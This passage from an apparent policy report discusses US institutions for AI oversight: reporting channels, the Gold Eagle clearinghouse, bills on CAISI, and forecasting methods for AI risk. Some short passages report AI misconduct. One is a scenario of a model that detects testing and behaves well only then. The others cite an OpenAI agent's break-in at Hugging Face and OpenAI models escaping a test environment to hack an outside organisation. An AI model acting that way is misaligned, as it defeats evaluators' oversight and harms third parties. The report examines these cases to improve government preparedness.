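The authors saw weaknesses in this choice. Biden's order relied on a defence production law that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of industry, so a court might have rejected it as a basis for permanent reporting. BIS also lacked the staff to act as coordinator and shared little of what it received with other agencies. The authors warned that the next administration might cancel the reporting duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so BIS lost its main advantage as a host. Horizon notes that neither the June 2026 order nor its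 accompanying memorandum gives BIS a task.

A more serious problem is that developers would be reporting dangerous capabilities to BIS, an office that can take their products off the market. This problem arose on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Congress could bar BIS from punishing a company for what it reports, but could hardly stop the government from acting on a real danger.

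The Federation of American Scientists memo lists other possible hosts:

- CAISI has expertise in AI and is not a regulator, so companies may be less afraid of it.
- CISA already runs channels for cyber threats and can hold working group meetings in private.
- The Energy Department has classified laboratories, but its technology office was much smaller than the other candidates.
- An outside body, such as Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, could do the work if no government office is available.

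CAISI looks like the best body to receive reports, because developers already let it test their models. But it belongs to the same department as BIS. When Congress asked about the June controls, the head of BIS named CAISI as the source of such risk assessments. Developers would probably want a written rule on when CAISI may pass their results to BIS.

Companies have legal reasons to stay silent no matter who hosts the system. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information may be breaking the law. Proving that a model can design an illegal drug could require making the drug. The longer report recommends exempting trade secrets from freedom of information requests, protecting whistleblowers, and shielding companies from some regulatory and antitrust claims.

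The proposed model for that shield is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. In late 2025 Congress extended the law only to 30 January 2026, and the House then included an extension to 30 September in a spending package, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. A company's lawyers are unlikely to recommend regular reporting under a shield that may expire within months.

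### Emergency preparedness

The clearinghouse works only if somebody recognises a danger and reports it. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which this might not happen. A company's AI research goes ten times faster with its new model, compared with two or three times faster with the previous one. Managers keep using the model because they fear a less careful competitor will overtake them. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact. The model behaves well in tests, but it can detect when it is being tested, so the results are unreliable. The clearinghouse might receive no report, or one that is wrongly reassuring.

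They therefore want the government to look for threats as well as wait for reports. They propose regular interviews, auditors inside companies, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. They also want written plans for particular emergencies, with triggers agreed in advance, and regular drills to test the plans. When they wrote in 2024, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks.

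Their approach also has a weakness, since officials must choose which emergencies to prepare for. The scenario assumes, among other things, that AI can greatly accelerate AI research and that developers may fail to control a model's goals. Wasil and colleagues call these assumptions plausible but not certain. Resident auditors would be expensive and intrusive if the assumptions are wrong. Drills are much cheaper and useful in almost any emergency, and one might have reduced how much officials had to improvise in June 2026.

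### What the government has set up since

None of the channels below does the whole job that Kraprayoon and colleagues had in mind.

| Channel | What it handles | Must companies report? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed clearinghouse | Dangerous capabilities of models | Yes, above the computing threshold | Not created |
| CISA's AI playbook | AI-related cyber incidents and flaws | No | Published in January 2025 |
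| AI information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | Threats to AI security | No | Still under discussion in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, including those that AI finds | No | Launched in July 2026 |

An information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is an organisation, usually private, through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the national cyber director to set one up for AI, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There has been little sign of progress since.

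One reason for the delay may be that it is unclear what a separate centre would add. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that companies should use the centres they already have. IT-ISAC has an interest in saying so, but a bank that receives a convincing fake email needs much the same warning whether or not AI wrote it. The case for a new channel is stronger for model capabilities, which a bank's security team would not normally discover. But the longer IAPS report argues for a government office for these instead, because the information is so sensitive and a centre for all AI risks might receive too many reports to act quickly.

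Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that President Trump ordered the Treasury in June to form within 30 days. The administration announced it on 14 July, and the White House (2026) said that it had already begun receiving reports of flaws and setting priorities. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Defense Department. Officials told reporters that they would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform for outside reports. In *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Jamison (2026) describes a tool that CISA and the Treasury released in August to identify duplicate reports and help validate them.

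This closely resembles the proposed reporting chain, except that Gold Eagle receives reports of software flaws, whereas the IAPS proposal was for reports that a model has become dangerous. A sudden increase in reported flaws could reveal a more capable model, but only after people had begun to use it, and it would reveal nothing about biological capabilities. NSA's classified benchmark under the same order fills part of the gap for cyber capabilities, but developers still decide whether to give the government early access.

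Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration did not explain at the launch how it would protect sensitive data. This matters because a central list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power companies would be valuable to an attacker.

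Companies may also hesitate to contribute. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, says industry participation could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. The Department of Homeland Security has also replaced a council in which infrastructure companies could discuss incidents with some protection from liability. The new council's charter omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Anthropic, which was expected to take part in Gold Eagle, already works with officials, but a voluntary system is least likely to reach companies that don't.

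### Incident reports as a warning

Kraprayoon and colleagues distinguish their system from incident reporting because they want to act before anyone is harmed. But an incident in a laboratory can also be an early warning. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, for example, gave governments some evidence of what similar agents might do once many more people used them.

The longer report bases its deadlines on cybersecurity rules. It cites a 2022 federal law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to CISA, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour. Such rules produce reports from victims, who may be unable to tell whether the attacker used AI. The AI developer may be able to see that in its own records but may not know who the victim was. An office that wanted to learn which models attackers use would therefore need reports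 from both victims and developers.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes a national system for tracking breaches that could match similar attacks and help identify those responsible. CISA would design it and then hand the routine work to a new federally funded research centre, which could offer continuity and technical expertise. CISA may need the help, since by June 2026 it was short of staff and on its third acting director, according to Horizon. The Treasury, which now runs Gold Eagle, had hardly worked on AI policy before Mythos.

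## US bills to fund, codify or replace the standards centre

Congress would have to pass a law to give CAISI new duties, steady funding or power over developers. By early December 2026 members had written at least eight bills and drafts to do some of this. The most modest would write the centre into law largely unchanged, and the most ambitious would create a cabinet department for AI. None has become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

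### Making the centre permanent

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. The bill would codify CAISI by writing its existence, duties and funding authority into statute. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that vote.

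The text put to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), contains these main provisions:

- The commerce secretary must establish the centre inside NIST within 60 days, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and appoint a director within three months.
- The centre tests models under voluntary agreements and assesses both American models and those of foreign adversaries.
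- It has no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them.
- The director "may" publish evaluations.
- The secretary may hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president.
- The bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but the whole section expires five years after enactment.

CAISI already does most of this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do similar work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

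Two clauses would change more than that. The first requires the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. If the hurried phone calls about Anthropic's models on 12 June count as an interagency process, the White House would have had to include the director in them, though officials could still have ignored the director's advice.

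The second clause covers information that developers give the centre. Officials could not publish it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. Developers would probably welcome this protection. But the text is unclear on whether results from the centre's own tests count as information the developer provided. If they do, the Commerce Department might be unable to act on the centre's finding that a model has a dangerous ability.

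Codification protects the centre mainly against abolition and against a secretary who wants to drop some of its duties. Transformer adds that the stability could help it recruit. Codification would not have prevented most of CAISI's troubles in 2026. The bill gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the White House could again remove a director after four days. Because publication is optional, an administration could again stop the reports by pressuring the director. Developers could still refuse to let the centre test their models. If the bill became law in early 2027, it would lapse in early 2032, partway through the last year for which it authorises money, and the protection against abolition would end with it.

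The Senate's counterpart, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, would also codify the centre. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, got an earlier version through the Commerce Committee in 2024, but it never reached a floor vote. Committees in both chambers have backed codification, but the bills have struggled to advance further.

### Why an authorization is not money

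An authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a set sum on a programme, but the money comes from a separate appropriation, which Congress usually decides every year. CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years without a statute of its own, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress could also authorise $20 million and still appropriate only $10 million, or nothing.

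Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources instead cited a procedural rule that stops House bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI.

Hardly anyone involved defended the lower figure. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported an increase, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because testers can earn far more in the private sector. The bill nevertheless authorises less than the $27 million that the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte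 also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 special hires. If Congress later provides more money, that cap could limit the centre as much as the budget does.

### The Great American AI Act and licensed auditors

Obernolte's larger plan is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Its 269 pages also cover the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move the centre out of NIST to another part of the Commerce Department, where the secretary would appoint its director.

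The centre would also license and oversee "independent verification organizations", private bodies that audit developers of frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but the current draft would not require them to follow its recommendations, so a company could release a model even if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

Supporters say that government testers cannot assess models alone because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on the access they can negotiate. Licensing would give them a steady market and attract money and talent to the science of measurement.

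The best counter-argument, made in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team might test their models faster and more independently than an industry built from scratch. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor with five possible clients has a reason to be lenient, because it cannot afford to lose one. A government tester does not need the fees, but CAISI's experience in June suggests that its superiors can keep its findings from the public. Private auditors would offer some protection against this only if they had the right to publish their findings.

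The institute was commenting on a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate each model before release but gives it no power to block the release. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may go ahead. With too few staff, CAISI would miss deadlines, and developers could release models before their evaluations were finished. Extra funding for CAISI would therefore make more difference under a mandatory testing law than it does now.

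The draft drew opposition over a different provision, a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, and Transformer judged in July that the ban had all but ended the draft's chances of passing in this Congress. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. Meanwhile, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, acting without a statute, set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

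### Adding a regulator

The June export controls strengthened the case for a regulator. In a commentary on the Great American AI Act, the Institute for Law & AI argues that Congress should legislate as soon as possible because Anthropic received no due process, even if the controls were justified. A statute could specify in advance when the government may stop a model and how a company can object.

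In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a first attempt, the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). The bill would also override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

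The July bill does not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the powers go to a new under secretary of commerce, whom the secretary would appoint alone. The president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. One of the world's most powerful AI regulators could take office without a hearing. The new under secretary would also have to borrow CAISI's testers or hire others.

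By early December, Trahan had revised the bill and two stronger proposals had appeared. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. This is a sharp change from June, when the bargain included overriding state law.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
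| Who tests models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards, and the secretary can block a model |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised text released | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft released 2 December |

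The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June at officials' request. Under a formal system, a developer could at least challenge the decision.

The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI the most. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in meaningful control of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For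 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that the act would also bring civil penalties for violations, and called it "a floor – not a ceiling" that lets states adopt stronger protections.

With these powers CAISI would no longer be a standards centre in the usual sense. The act would legally require developers to give it the access they now give voluntarily. CAISI would lose some goodwill, but developers could no longer withdraw that access. It would also need many more staff. Even ten evaluators at each of five companies would make fifty, not counting the people needed to write standards and examine foreign models.

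The delay before most of the act takes effect is a bigger problem. The secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost at once, but most other provisions would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in spring 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until autumn 2028. Until then, CAISI would have to test several generations of models under voluntary agreements.

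Other senators are working on their own versions. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators circulated a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. In October Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI, including a federal role in testing. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so her principles may influence the next bill more than the drafts Republicans helped write.

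### Where should the centre be?

The AI Security and Innovation Act keeps the centre in NIST but lets the commerce secretary study moving it, though only to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency there. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have also considered the departments of energy, defence and state in private talks.

| Location | Strongest reason for | Strongest reason against |
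|---|---|---|
| NIST | Developers trust a measurement agency that cannot punish them | Senior officials can easily overlook it |
| Elsewhere in the Commerce Department | It could license auditors without turning NIST into a regulator | The department's main mission is to promote economic growth |
| Energy Department | It has national security laboratories and supercomputers | Much of the work would be secret, so outsiders could not use or check it |
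| Standalone agency | Safety would not compete with another mission | It would take longest to build |

The Commerce Department has a conflict of interest, but moving the centre to the Energy Department would not entirely remove it. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which gives it the equipment for large tests but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it would test.

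In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a secure testing programme in the Energy Department to give Congress evidence for later regulation. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would also require the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for keeping even nationalisation among the options. The approach makes sense if Congress does not yet know what to regulate, but it is less attractive after a year in which officials have twice had to decide whether a model could be released.

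Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, announced in September, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department's secretary could argue with the Treasury on equal terms. But in March the White House asked Congress not to create any new body to make AI rules, so the current president would probably veto the bill.

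Moving CAISI would not by itself give it much influence, since it had little in June even though its own department imposed the controls. The better reason to move it is to separate testing from enforcement. If Congress wants the government to be able to license or block models, it could leave the testers in NIST and give those powers to another office, which would have to disclose publicly which test results it relied on.

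### Two designs from the Federation of American Scientists

The Federation of American Scientists has published two detailed designs for a larger institution. The first, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would turn CAISI into "CAISI+" and keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67–155 million a year, after $155–275 million to set up. Obernolte's $100 million and IFP's estimate of $84 million both fall within the annual range.

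Much of the set-up cost would go on secure computers. Some tests require the model's weights, and a tester who holds those weights becomes a target for foreign spies. The memo therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by states. It could be small, because testing needs perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas xAI's Colossus cluster for training models has 200,000. Without such a facility, CAISI+ could not safely hold a company's weights and would have to rely on the access the company offered.

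The proposal is also meant to get officials to listen to the director. By law, the director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, could submit assessments for the president's daily intelligence briefing, and could call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. These powers go well beyond the seat in Obernolte's bill. The president could still ignore the advice, but after an emergency meeting officials could hardly claim that they had not heard the warning. The memo leaves open whether CAISI+ should have powers to compel evidence, like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, and recommends that the White House study the question first.

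The second design addresses recruitment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center, which an outside organisation runs for the government under a long-term contract. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is one. Such a laboratory is not bound by civil service pay limits. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the limit that applies to most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. According to the memo, the laboratory is unlikely to match those salaries but could attract people who want to publish and to choose important problems.

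The memo describes a prototype laboratory with a few dozen researchers, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. CAISI would oversee the laboratory, and the department would set its goals but leave the methods to the researchers.

That distance would make it harder for officials to interfere with particular experiments, but the laboratory would still depend on the department, which would control its contract and could decide what to ask of it. The memo also proposes that the laboratory support American AI exports, which would give it the same conflict CAISI has between promoting American models and measuring them. Similar centres have suffered from micromanagement by their sponsors and from missions that kept expanding.

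Recent centres have taken about 18 months to establish. At that pace, one announced in January 2027 would open in mid-2028, and the department would have to rely on CAISI's present staff until then. Obernolte's bill could help sooner, because the secretary could start hiring the 15 experts once the bill became law and Congress had provided the money.

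## How a small office can anticipate AI-enabled harms

An office with a dozen or even thirty specialists cannot test every AI model or follow every possible attacker. It has to identify growing dangers with little staff time and assign its few testers to them. It can extrapolate measured trends, model threats, watch warning indicators, run forecasting panels, rehearse scenarios and leave some routine work to AI tools.

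### Extending a measured trend

To extrapolate a trend, an office needs a series of comparable measurements. METR, the non-profit evaluator, publishes the best-known series in AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, more than a hundred in all, and fits a curve to the results:

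p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and σ is the function CAISI uses to compare models. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. This takes at least one to two weeks, though in theory it could take a day, because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people must check suspicious runs for cheating. Two or three engineers could probably maintain a series of these measurements if somebody else had built the tasks.

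For years the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase a year. *METR time horizons*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, puts the more recent rate at about tenfold a year, so forecasts based on the older trend soon proved too low. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR soon estimated about 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader. By early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

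The opposite mistake is to treat a sudden jump as the start of a new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that if the jump to Mythos Preview had started a trend of one doubling a month, an 87-hour horizon would grow to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of full-time work. The article treats this as unlikely.

Test tasks can also be too short to measure the most capable models reliably. METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, and the margin of error on that 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

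It is also unclear how far the line applies outside the test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much office work, although it covers software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a test task, but a gap this large means the graph can't be used to forecast what an attacker could automate.

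METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *General capability and capabilities generally* raises a more fundamental objection, that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because hours are a real unit, but a two-hour task may not be twice as dangerous as a one-hour task.

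An office should therefore publish a range based on at least two growth rates. A figure of 12 hours grows to about 39 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, and to 96 hours if it doubles every four. If a planned measure would make sense at both figures, officials don't need to wait to learn which is right.

### Could a few analysts have foreseen the energy shortage?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) claims that a small team could have predicted AI's demand for electricity years ahead, by 2022 at the latest. "Straight lines on graphs could have told us the future," it writes. It cites research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, and a 2022 study of how fast that computing power was growing. AFPI would model the office on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends.

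In 2022, an analyst could have forecast the power needed for the largest models with a simple calculation. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the computing used for these models quadruples every year while chips become a third more energy-efficient. The power needed then triples every year and grows 27-fold in three years. If computing only doubles each year, power grows about 3.4-fold over the same three years. The two forecasts differ by a factor of eight, and a power company would plan very differently for each.

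The analyst would also have needed to know how many companies would train such models, how many people would use them, and how quickly utilities could connect new data centres. Straight-line extrapolation did not provide those numbers, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022.

Growth in data centres' electricity use had already slowed once. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2016 that their use in the United States rose by almost 90% between 2000 and 2005, but by only about 4% between 2010 and 2014, as operators made their equipment more efficient. An office that extrapolated from the early growth would have warned of a shortage that did not arrive in that decade. Processor clock speeds also rose for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot.

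Forecasters have also expected too much of newer technologies. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting contests) took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with events. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

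The same tournament offers some support for AFPI, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. But the institute explains that many questions concerned things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

AFPI's claim is therefore about half right. A few analysts could have told the government by 2022 that electricity might limit AI if spending kept growing, and officials could have begun cheap preparations such as studying permits and grid connections. The analysts could not have given a reliable date or amount. AFPI also chose its example in hindsight, knowing that the trend had continued. A fair test would count how many of all the trends such an office would have projected in 2019 continued as projected.

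### From an attacker's goal to a warning indicator

Threat modelling shows how a trend could lead to a harm. The analyst names an actor and its goal, lists the steps needed to reach it, marks the ones the actor cannot manage today, and asks which of those AI could make possible. Two simplified cases show the result.

| | Ransomware gang | Small group seeking a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lock a hospital's files for money | Cause an outbreak |
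| Already has | Phishing, stolen passwords, rented malware | Some training in biology |
| Missing ability | Finding and exploiting new flaws quickly | Solving problems in the laboratory |
| What AI might supply | Working exploits | Expert advice when an experiment fails |
| What still stands in the way | Updated systems, offline backups | Materials, practical skill, screening of DNA orders |
| Possible indicator | A free model completes a simulated network attack | Novices with AI do better in a supervised, harmless laboratory task |

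One specialist per field could probably draft such a model in two or three weeks, with access to intelligence about the actors. The testers can then use the fourth row to decide what to measure.

In biology, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on a test of laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, while human experts scored 31% on questions within their own specialities. Expert advice may therefore no longer be scarce. But the test measures only knowledge, so an office would be wrong to report the scores as proof that novices can make a pathogen. It would need separate evidence for the table's row on materials and practical skill.

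A threat model can also omit an actor. According to CNAS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked an outside organisation. A table that listed only gangs and states as actors would have left out the AI models themselves.

A warning indicator lets an office watch for the missing ability. Each indicator needs a threshold, a data source, and an action that someone has agreed to take when the threshold is crossed. One analyst can maintain a dozen indicators part-time if the data already exist.

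In April and May 2026, a large forecasting panel estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Models had already made 84% of the progress that experts expected by December. An office with a rule such as "revise all cyber forecasts if half the year's expected growth arrives by June" would have had to revise them immediately.

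Indicators fail most often because they respond to something other than what they are meant to track. NCSC's count of attacks, for example, could also rise because of a war. Indicators can also stop changing when they are most needed. Once models exceed 16 hours on METR's older tasks, a flat line might mean that progress has stopped or that the test is too easy.

### How well experts predicted AI progress

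A structured forecast begins with a question whose answer can later be checked. Each participant gives a probability privately, reads the others' reasons without knowing who wrote them, and may revise. The organiser takes the median and later scores it against the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this anonymous exchange the Delphi method. The review warns that the wording of questions, the choice of experts and the first number mentioned can all distort answers. It adds that asking the same people repeatedly helps separate real changes of mind from noise.

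The record on AI is poor. These are the average probabilities that participants in the 2022 tournament gave to what then happened, in per cent:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
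| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The Brier score penalizes such confidence when the forecast is wrong. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, 2.3% scores 0.95 and 8.6% scores 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

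*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts an earlier forecasting error. In 2021, forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but Google's Minerva model scored about 50%. Experts did even worse than forecasters in that comparison but better on AI in the 2022 tournament, so an office has no clear reason to ask only one of the two groups.

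More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. In spring 2026, the same panel's experts predicted that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2028. Mythos Preview's task length is 3 hours 6 minutes. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours in under six months. For the 2030 forecast to be right, each doubling would have to take more than two and a half years.

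The case for moving forecasts earlier is strongest for benchmarks, where forecasters have been especially likely to be too cautious. Moving every forecast earlier would be too simple. According to FutureSearch, which helped with the timeline for the AI 2027 scenario, the scenario's team pushed its dates back during 2025, partly because progress was slightly slower than it had expected. The team published a major update in April 2026, after METR's doubling time had fallen to four months.

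A small office can run a panel of forecasters. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters gave forecasts conditional on hypothetical test results. Conditional forecasts suit an office with its own testers, because officials learn in advance what a given result would mean. One organiser could run a panel of that size each quarter. The median forecast is worth calculating because it was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast in the 2022 tournament.

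When a panel produces nothing an office can score, the questions were usually too vague. Cotra, for example, predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra first thought the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous. Good scores on short-term questions also do not show whom to trust about catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

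### Rehearsals and AI tools

Scenario exercises test whether anyone could act on a forecast. The organiser describes a plausible event to officials, releases more information in stages, and asks at each stage who decides, under which law, and what they still need to know. CNAS recommends regular exercises with government, companies and non-profits, contingency plans for particular AI risks, and a formal review after each real incident. One person can prepare a half-day exercise in a few weeks, though the participants' time is the larger expense.

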